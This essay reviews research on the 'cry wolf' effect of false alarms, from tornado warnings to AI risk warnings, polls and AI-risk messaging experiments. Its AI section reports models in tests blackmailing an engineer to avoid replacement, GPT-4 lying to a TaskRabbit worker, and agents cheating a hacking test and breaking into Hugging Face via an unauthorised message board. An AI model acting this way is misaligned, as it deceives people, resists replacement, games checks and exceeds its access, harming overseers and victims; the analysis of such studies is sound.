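*F* is the local false alarm ratio, from 0 to 1. *W* is 1 if forecasters issued a warning for the tornado and 0 if they didn't. The other terms cover the number of people in the tornado's path, its strength and the share of people living in mobile homes. According to the model, a warning cuts casualties by a little more than half, and a 10-percentage-point increase in the false alarm ratio raises them by about 6%.

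Warnings are meant to prevent deaths and injuries, so these results deserve more weight than what people say they would do. But neither team observed anyone ignoring a warning. Cho and Kurdzo wrote that the effect was "likely due to" people having heard too many false alarms, but they did not test this explanation.

Their formula assumes that a high false alarm ratio raises casualties by the same percentage whether or not there was a warning. But if false alarms kill people by making them ignore warnings, the ratio should make little difference when a tornado strikes without warning. Researchers could test this by estimating the effect separately for tornadoes with and without warnings. If unwarned tornadoes also killed more people in places with high ratios, something else about those places would have to be responsible.

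Several factors other than lost trust could explain why casualties are higher where false alarms are more common. Forecasters count a warning as false if nobody confirms a tornado, and tornadoes are harder to confirm in empty countryside or at night. Rural areas may also have slower ambulances and fewer solid shelters, and people who are asleep may miss a warning. Earlier research had found that season and time of day predict casualties, but Cho and Kurdzo left both out because their cost model could not use them. They also found that the false alarm ratio rose from about 67% close to a radar to about 76% further away, where the radar picture is coarser. Forecasters might also issue less precise warnings in those areas, which could lead to more deaths even if residents trusted the warnings completely.

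### How many false alarms residents think there are

False alarms can reduce compliance through distrust only if people notice them in some way. Two surveys suggest that most people greatly underestimate how common they are.

Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010. They asked how frequent false alarms were in the respondent's area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). About 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of tornado warnings were false in most of the areas. The answers correlated very weakly with the actual false alarm ratio in the respondent's county (*r* = 0.075), and the correlation was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other factors.

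*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a 2016 online survey of more than 4,000 residents of 12 south-eastern states. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the frequency of false tornado alarms at 39 on average. The actual false alarm ratio in their counties averaged about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Perceived and actual figures were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

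This gap could explain why people keep responding to unreliable warnings. Someone who matches probabilities and thinks that 39% of warnings are false would respond to 61% of them, even if only 13% are true.

However, both surveys asked how *frequent* false alarms were, and researchers then compared the answers with the *share* of warnings that were false. The average respondent in the 2016 surveys lived in a county that had received about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. Someone who hears two false alarms a year can reasonably call them infrequent, even if every warning has been false. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from how the question was worded.

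People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them mentioned lies. About 7% thought of siren tests or malfunctions, and 2% said false alarms do not exist. A person who counts only unjustified warnings may report far fewer false alarms than the National Weather Service does.

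Lim and colleagues' respondents rated the accuracy of tornado alerts at about 64 out of 100, but those who thought false alarms were more common didn't rate the alerts as less accurate. This is another sign that the respondents weren't thinking of the official ratio. They may have judged accuracy by whether a bad storm arrived, with or without a tornado.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, compared answers from a large regional survey with official records of warnings and tornadoes. They found, by contrast, that people's views of the warning system's accuracy depended partly on the errors that had actually occurred near them, as well as on their knowledge and demographic background. People who thought the system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to choose protective action when they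 imagined a future warning.

Even if all these links are real, the overall effect could be tiny. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between actual and perceived errors, between perceived errors and trust, and between trust and intended action. If nothing else connects actual errors to intended action, their correlation will be 0.3³, or about 0.03. Researchers could then find every link in one survey and find no connection between actual errors and intended action in another.

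People who already distrust the government may also remember its false alarms better than its successes. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms, but they interviewed people only once, so they could not tell whether the trust or the perception of false alarms came first.

### Whether people take shelter less often

Both survey teams also asked what people had done when they were warned. Trainor and colleagues asked about an event within the previous month or so, which gives better evidence than asking about an imaginary one. They found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. They believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarm ratios and protective action. Lim and colleagues found no such link.

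The table shows the effect of a local false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher, converted from the published results. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Study | Outcome | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Kurdzo | Deaths and injuries per tornado | +6% | +3% to +9% |
| Trainor and colleagues | Odds of any protective action | −18% | −29% to −6% |
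| Trainor and colleagues | Odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing | −39% | −52% to −23% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | Odds of protective action | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | Odds of protective action | +3% | −6% to +13% |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since the ranges for protective action barely overlap. The two teams must have measured different things, or at least one estimate was biased.

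The evidence from Trainor and colleagues is weaker than 804 interviews would normally provide, because everyone in a county shares the same false alarm ratio. In effect, the study compares 17 counties. Other differences between those counties could have produced the result, and the statistical model doesn't seem to have allowed for this.

The most obvious difference is in the storms themselves. Some of the 17 events were violent tornadoes, two were false alarms, and one was a tornado in the Bronx that forecasters had missed. People shelter more when they can see or hear a tornado coming. The researchers did not adjust for the strength of the storm, and they included the year of the event when they calculated each county's ratio. A false alarm could therefore raise a county's ratio and also give residents less reason to shelter, even if earlier warnings had no effect on them. Only 11% of the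 people they tried to reach took part, and 31% of those who did were over 65, compared with an average of 13% in the counties. The researchers urged significant caution about the result.

The larger study has different weaknesses. Lim and colleagues asked people to remember what they had done after an alert, which could have been long ago. They counted collecting supplies as protective action, as well as going to a safe place. Most of their respondents lived in places where nearly all warnings were false, so they had few people with reliable warnings to compare them with. The false alarm ratios were also imprecise, because in a county with 12 warnings in five years, one tornado lowers the ratio from 100% to 92%. Such random variation tends to hide a real effect.

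People who thought false alarms were *more* common were slightly more likely to say they had taken action. This is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, and Lim and colleagues called it puzzling. Perhaps people who always go to the basement remember more false alarms because they have wasted more time there. Or some people may give high numbers on every scale, which would explain why higher ratings for false alarms did not go with lower ratings for accuracy, and why high ratings on both questions went with more reported action.

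Studies in other places suggest the opposite. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study of Nebraska undergraduates, who were less likely to seek shelter if they thought false alarms were common. They also cite a study of the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, where residents accustomed to frequent false alarms did not respond in time. The differences could be regional, because south-eastern tornadoes are often weak and brief and residents there may be more used to false alarms. But the studies also used different questions and samples, so nobody can yet separate the effect of place from that of method.

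The 2016 surveys also tested Breznitz's idea that false alarms make people feel foolish. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how often they felt various emotions during a tornado warning and after one that proved false. Relief was 1.63 points higher after a false alarm, and gratitude was 1.38 points higher. Embarrassment rose by only 0.12 points, and anger did not measurably change. Respondents may have underreported embarrassment, but most seem to have been glad the tornado did not come.

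Their answers about future warnings were less consistent. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings, so some people must have agreed with both. These answers are compatible if people intend to pay attention to the next warning but check it before they act, and 55% said they would look for more information first.

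### The size of the warned area

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as true if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area while the warning is in force. A resident may count it as true only if the tornado comes close enough to see or do damage, so a warning that the agency counts as true can seem false to nearly everyone who heard it.

Forecasters warned whole counties until October 2007, when they began to draw smaller warning areas around each storm. According to Cho and Kurdzo, the average warned area shrank from 2,370 to 967 square kilometres, but the false alarm ratio fell only from 76% to 72%.

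Residents gained much more from this change than the official ratio suggests. The average path of a tornado rated 3 on the 0–5 Enhanced Fujita scale covers about 5.9 square kilometres. If every true warning involved one tornado of this size, a randomly chosen spot in a warned area would have had about a 0.06% chance of being hit under the old system and has about a 0.17% chance under the new one, almost three times as high. Most tornadoes are weaker and have smaller paths, so the real chances are lower.

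If a warning counts as false unless a tornado hits the resident's own house, more than 99% of warnings are false everywhere, and residents would hardly notice a difference between official false alarm ratios of 70% and 80%. This is one reason their estimates could be unrelated to the official figures. It also suggests that people who respond to warnings don't need tornadoes to have hit their own house very often. They may consider a warning justified if there was a tornado in the next town, or even just a frightening storm.

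Researchers have to choose an area too. A county's official record can include warnings that many residents never heard because they covered only a distant corner of the county. A record for a smaller area matches individual experience better but contains very few tornadoes, so it is less precise. Simmons and Sutter reduced this problem by trying several areas and periods. The two survey teams used only county records, one team's covering three years and the other's five.

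### False alarms and missed events

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed tornadoes or later warnings, but whether they should depends on how much harm each kind of error causes. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. Although their estimate is the best evidence that false alarms do harm, it is therefore not a reason to withhold warnings.

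Lim and colleagues went further and advised forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it. That advice depends on their finding that false alarms didn't reduce protective action. If the casualty studies are right, each extra false alarm slightly raises the expected casualties from later tornadoes, and forecasters should weigh that harm against the chance that the current tornado is real.

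The public may also forgive false alarms more easily. For *Which forecast errors matter most?*, Sauter and Wapler (2026) surveyed visitors at two open days of the German weather service in 2024 and 2025. Posters described leisure plans and a forecast that turned out wrong. Visitors cast 1,424 votes, grading each forecast from 1 (excellent) to 6 (insufficient).

| What the forecast got wrong | Plans cancelled, weather better than forecast | Weather worse than forecast |
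|---|---|---|
| Location | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Timing | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| Intensity | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Breaks in the rain | 3.46 | 4.35 |
| Average | 3.36 | 3.85 |

Visitors graded missed events (right-hand column) worse than false alarms for all four kinds of error, though the difference for timing errors was very small. They were volunteers, probably more interested in the weather than most people, and they saw the posters in a fixed order at each event. The stories were also about spoiled outings, where cancelling is a minor inconvenience. A family that has driven for hours to escape a hurricane might grade a false alarm much worse. The grades measure satisfaction rather than whether someone would act on the next warning.

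### How large the effect could be

The strongest evidence that false alarms have an effect outside the laboratory is that deaths and injuries rise with the local false alarm ratio. Two teams found this using different methods and data from largely different years, and neither relied on people's memories. Most of the laboratory work, including LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, found an effect in the same direction.

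Surveys could easily miss such an effect if false alarms mainly delay people. Someone who hears a siren, turns on the television, looks outside and then goes to the basement will truthfully report taking shelter. The delay doesn't matter in a hurricane evacuation that lasts a day, but it can be fatal in a tornado. Casualties could rise even where people take shelter as often as elsewhere. This would also explain why Dow and Cutter found so little harm, since their respondents had plenty of time to follow the storm on television.

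The best argument for a small effect is that the people in these studies usually had information besides the alarm. Controllers could check radar, and coastal residents could watch the Weather Channel. In Manzey's simulated plant, students who could check an alarm rarely ignored it, even when 90% of alarms were false. Residents who check warnings for themselves have less need to judge them by past performance, as long as they have time to check before the danger arrives.

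The casualty figures also suggest a small effect, even if false alarms caused the entire increase in casualties. Suppose the false alarm ratio in an area rises from 75% to 85%, so that the share of true warnings falls from 25% to 15%. If people complied in proportion to that share, compliance would fall by 40%. In Cho and Kurdzo's model, a warning prevents about 56% of casualties. If that benefit comes from compliance, losing 40% of it would raise the casualties of tornadoes with warnings by about 50%. Cho and Kurdzo estimate an increase of 6%, which corresponds to losing about 5% of the benefit. Simmons and Sutter's estimates of 12–29% more deaths are also well below 50%, though this comparison assumes that one standard deviation in their data was about 10 percentage points.

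The same calculation casts doubt on the largest survey result. If half of residents normally shelter, a 39% drop in the odds would reduce that share to about 38%, and casualties should rise by about 30%. Something other than distrust therefore probably explains much of the difference between the counties that Trainor and colleagues studied.

Residents clearly don't match their responses to the official reliability of tornado warnings. They could still be matching them to how reliable they believe the warnings are, since those beliefs hardly vary with the official record. The surveys conflict on this. Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the system was inaccurate were less willing to act, whereas Lim and colleagues found that people who reported more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted. A better survey would ask people how many of the last ten warnings they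 heard had come true, then record what they did, and how quickly, after the next one.

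## AI warnings and the charge of crying wolf, 2019–2026

The US National Weather Service can check a tornado warning within hours and record the result, but there is no similar official record for warnings about AI. Critics who accuse AI researchers and companies of crying wolf therefore have to decide for themselves which past warnings to count and what would make one false, and their choices have differed widely.

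### The blackmail tests of 2025

Many AI safety findings are test results. In a misalignment demonstration, researchers show an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. One of the best-known examples comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of the set-up.

Researchers had Claude Opus 4 play a company assistant with access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic later tested 16 models from several developers. Of the five whose results Fortune (2025) reported, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed most often, in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 least often, in 79%.

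Anthropic invented the company, the engineer and the affair. The percentages describe what the models did in that one story, not how often AI assistants blackmail people. If one real workplace task in a million resembled the story, a 96% rate would mean about one blackmail attempt per million tasks. Anthropic also ran a more extreme version, in which the AI could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called this version "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely to occur than the blackmail scenario.

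Anthropic was warning about what such systems might do if companies gave them more independence and more access to private information, and unlike a tornado warning, its warning had no expiration date.

### GPT-2 and the extinction statements

The charge of crying wolf is older than these tests. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given, but released only a much smaller version. The company was concerned that people would use such models to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called the decision an experiment and said the company was not sure it was right, according to The Next Web. Many news reports that day instead described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release.

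Packt Hub reported that many machine learning researchers supported OpenAI's caution, while others accused the company of spreading fear, making its work harder to reproduce or staging a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited the episode as a false alarm ever since.

Two public statements in 2023 warned of much greater dangers, though neither gave a date for a catastrophe. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

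At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world too.

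Roose and Guo assumed different track records. In the one Roose described, every harmless release counts as a false alarm, so AI safety advocates have been wrong dozens of times. Guo's consists of other people's warnings about other machines, mostly from before anyone now working on AI was born. A listener who counted only dated predictions of an AI catastrophe would find very few that had failed, and so would have almost no track record to judge by.

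Some critics judge a warning by the record of the person who gives it. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, uses the forecast's failure to argue against AI "doomerism" in general. The mistake is a fair reason to doubt Hinton's timing, but it is weaker evidence against his current warning that people may be unable to control an AI more capable than themselves.

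### Criticism of the demonstrations

The most detailed criticism came from 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on AI safety. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers do not share, and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

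The ape researchers had relied heavily on striking anecdotes. For example, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him. After Terrace published this, funders abandoned the field.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI studies. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. Many studies also had no proper comparison condition. If researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, it may sometimes ignore the second instruction. A model might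 waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert but also informed that another is better, and nobody would find that alarming.

They criticised the blackmail test because its story put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal, as Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material. In their view, the test showed that models can produce harmful behaviour but gave little evidence of how often they would do so in less contrived situations.

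Summerfield and colleagues criticised the methods used to look for scheming, not the record of true and false alarms, and they did not accuse anyone of crying wolf. They wrote that they wanted better methods because the risks deserved to be taken seriously. They also discussed the trade-off behind the fable, between false alarms and missed events. Some researchers argue that even weak evidence of scheming should count, because scheming could be so disastrous that a false alarm would do much less harm than a missed event. Summerfield and colleagues answered that the size of a danger should not change how people assess the evidence for it, and that work which isn't credible damages the entire field.

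The two positions can be reconciled. A 10% chance of disaster can justify a burdensome precaution, as in the case of Roulston and Smith's villagers. But a researcher who reports that chance as a discovery that AI systems are scheming will lose credibility if the disaster doesn't happen, and there is a 90% chance that it won't.

Other critics object that AI companies control the evidence. *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, an essay on a personal website, argues that companies announce alarming behaviour but decide what the public sees and when, so outsiders cannot run a neutral test. Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, adds that OpenAI has a motive to describe its AI as dangerous, because investors take this to mean that it is powerful.

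A motive can undermine a warning even if the source has never given a false one. If a company would announce a danger whether or not one existed, its hit rate and false alarm rate are equal, so its announcement should not change what anybody believes about the danger.

### The reply from people who warn about AI

Defenders of the warnings say that most were conditional, not predictions of imminent disaster. The result could be catastrophic if developers build much more capable systems without learning to control them. A call to regulate models above a certain size is likewise a precaution, not a forecast that the next such model will kill people. In 2023, Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within five to 20 years, so defenders say nobody can fairly call that warning false before 2043.

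They also argue that a sensible person should give many warnings that come to nothing. If a wolf attack would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth shouting whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. This is sound for the person shouting, but the neighbours must also weigh what they lose by responding. Roulston and Smith's villagers, for example, should stay at home unless the chance is above 10%, so when it is between 1% and 10% they should ignore a warning that the boy is right to give.

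A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years correcting the date fault known as the millennium bug, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. The same may happen with the blackmail tests. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original tests. Someone who reran them on a newer model and saw no blackmail could wrongly conclude that the warning had been a false alarm, when the problem had since been fixed.

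Defenders say other warnings have come true. AI-written spam and propaganda are now common, which is roughly what OpenAI feared in 2019. OpenAI's warning therefore counts as a false alarm if it was about GPT-2 itself, but as correct if it was about programs of that kind.

Some defenders admit that these replies have a weakness, because a conditional warning without a date can never be proved wrong and so can't build a good track record either. At least one defender conceded in early 2025 that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if AI able to disempower humanity had not appeared within ten years.

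### Forecasts of AI progress

Critics often treat warnings about AI as hype, along with companies' promises about how quickly it will improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked those promises and other forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

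The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

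This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies make up their systems' abilities, which is part of Thickstun's suspicion. It is a limited scorecard, because Todd chose which forecasts to include and was one of the forecasters. More importantly, these were forecasts of progress, not warnings of harm, and a person can be right that AI will soon do research mathematics but wrong that it will be dangerous. Todd also noted that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, which is what most forecasters had expected.

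### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The evaluation group METR sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, put the number of agents using the board at about 1,200. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills. They found a way to cheat within four hours, then worked on getting the scoring system to accept their cheats.

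Many people saw the break-in as a true alarm. Part of the criticism of the blackmail tests did not apply to it, because the victim was a real company and no researcher had scripted the attack. It also partly addressed the complaint about a lack of neutral evidence, although the investigators had only six days and worked on OpenAI's premises.

The break-in was a true alarm for some warnings but not for others. It strongly supports researchers' long-standing warnings that AI systems would cheat on badly designed tests, and Summerfield and colleagues had themselves accepted the evidence for that. It gives much less support to predictions of human extinction and has no direct bearing on warnings about blackmail.

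That same month, Thickstun doubted OpenAI's account of the break-in and referred back to GPT-2. This is a clear example of the cry-wolf effect, since an alarm in 2019 weakened one person's response to another seven years later. One commentator's response doesn't show how common that reaction was.

### Polls before and after

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the break-in, though they should have been fairly relaxed by 2026 if years of warnings had used up their patience. In June, Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, reported on a Pew Research poll in which adults took an overwhelmingly negative view of AI, although they were using it more than ever. That month, London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* gave one likely reason, reporting that half of Americans feared AI could put someone in their household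 out of work.

In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and several industry figures also gave warnings. Pollsters immediately surveyed the public. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In October, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who held that view at 64%.

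These figures show widespread concern, but pollsters have to repeat a question to find out whether concern had grown. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* all report repeated questions.

| Poll | View of AI | Earlier | September 2026 |
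|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | Little different (March) | 53% |
| YouGov, liberals | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| YouGov, conservatives | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The Reuters figure was the highest since Reuters first asked the question in March, but the rise from August could be chance. If both polls had about 1,200 respondents, the true change could be anywhere from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. The August poll also came after the break-in, so this comparison can capture only the effect of later events. Quinnipiac asked its question before and after both the break-in and the resignation, and the answers barely changed, perhaps because people don't expect rogue agents to affect their daily lives.

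Comparing different polls can suggest a change in opinion that never happened. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) and WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) were published on the same day in October. The WOAI article put the share with a negative view at 57%, 18 points above the 39% in a Reuters poll a month earlier. But half of the Reuters respondents were unsure or gave no answer, and 78% of those who gave an opinion were negative.

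Data on attention have the same problem. In late August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 Americans to name the country's most important problem. AI was not on the list of answers, and only 7% chose "other". A month later, 69% of Reuters' respondents had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Attention probably rose, but the two questions are too different to show by how much.

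Even a clear rise in concern would not show that people had revised their opinion of the warners. The break-in improved the track record of those who had warned about uncontrolled agents, but it was also frightening in itself, so someone who had never heard an AI warning could have become just as worried by reading about it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people how many past warnings they thought had come true, or randomly vary what people were told about those warnings.

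The difference between liberals and conservatives is another reason for caution. Both groups lived through the same events, yet concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Liberals and conservatives may disagree about how reliable past warnings have been, or they may be following their parties without considering past warnings at all.

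People also seem able to fear AI without trusting the companies that warn about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% held both views. Similarly, in 1996 few South Carolina residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source on hurricanes, but most still evacuated for Hurricane Fran.

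## Survey experiments on AI risk messages and discredited warnings, 2023–2026

In a survey experiment, researchers give people different messages at random and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment gives each group a similar mix of ages, politics and earlier opinions about AI, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the messages caused the difference. Polls can't show whether a warning changed anyone's mind, because the whole country hears the same news at once.

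A survey experiment can measure only the effect of what the researchers vary. Comparing an extinction warning with no message can show that the warning worries people. To learn whether people would worry less if earlier warnings had failed, researchers also have to vary what they tell them about those warnings.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about AI causing human extinction draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

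The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

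Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
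|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.05 |
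| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only about half as large as a share of the scale's length, and could be due to chance. The control group had read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any alarming news about AI.

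Only one result in the table supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact. The third experiment found no such drop, and its result is hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. One possible reason is that participants in the second experiment each rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in the third rated all of them. Another is that half of the participants in the second experiment were British.

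In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. This is a fair reading for individuals, but people can rate every problem as important, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings do not distract individuals from present problems, but leaves open whether the warnings change regulators' priorities or research funding.

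### Which warnings people find most compelling

Campaigners care more about which warning gets people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and wanted to build public pressure for AI regulation.

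In October 2025, a survey experiment tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Over 15 questions, a typical respondent saw each message three or four times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last.

This ranking can't show that extinction warnings fail, because the survey had no comparison group that read nothing. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people more willing to act. For the same reason, the ranking doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raise concern about catastrophe. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could pull a theme well down, as a line about a chatbot therapist did for mental health.

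In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial of warnings about different AI harms with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, gives the warnings' scores on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index probably sets the highest-scoring theme at 100 and scales the others to it, so a score of 14 would not mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

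The essay's figures deserve some caution. It also reports that the Seismic Foundation found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for that foundation, describe this concern as steady at around 60%.

Social Change Lab said in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it wanted evidence AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its recent donors, who also funded work on climate and animal rights, included the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The low score for extinction was bad news for many of the campaigners the lab hoped to help, which makes it less likely that the lab was just telling them what they wanted to hear.

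Trippenbach and colleagues explained the weakness of extinction messages partly by people's reluctance to think about death. They also thought that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A test of arguments *for* AI favours the last explanation. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the corporate consultancy Teneo, describes a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults. The promise of shorter hospital waiting times persuaded people more than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society. A general preference for the familiar and concrete can explain both results, whereas reluctance to think about death can't explain why a grand promise did worse than a modest one.

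In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to this line of work, criticising organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. These experiments measure persuasion, not accuracy, so the most persuasive warning may not be about the most serious danger. Choosing warnings this way could also weaken later ones. If people learn that campaigners picked a danger because it tested well, they can infer little from that choice about how likely the danger is.

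### From concern to policy support and action

A message that changes attitudes may do little to change behaviour. The clearest example comes from another Social Change Lab trial, which was not about AI. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 3,500 British adults to read one of five arguments for protest rights or an unrelated text.

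All five arguments made attitudes more positive, and three made people more willing to act. Only one increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by two percentage points. If the six groups were equal in size, that was about 12 extra people in a group of 580.

The argument that made people more willing to act described protests that had worked. Texts that presented protest as a right under threat, or the policing of protests as unjust, had no more effect than the unrelated text. This fits the response threshold, which is lower when a response works better. Evidence that protest works can therefore persuade people to act even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

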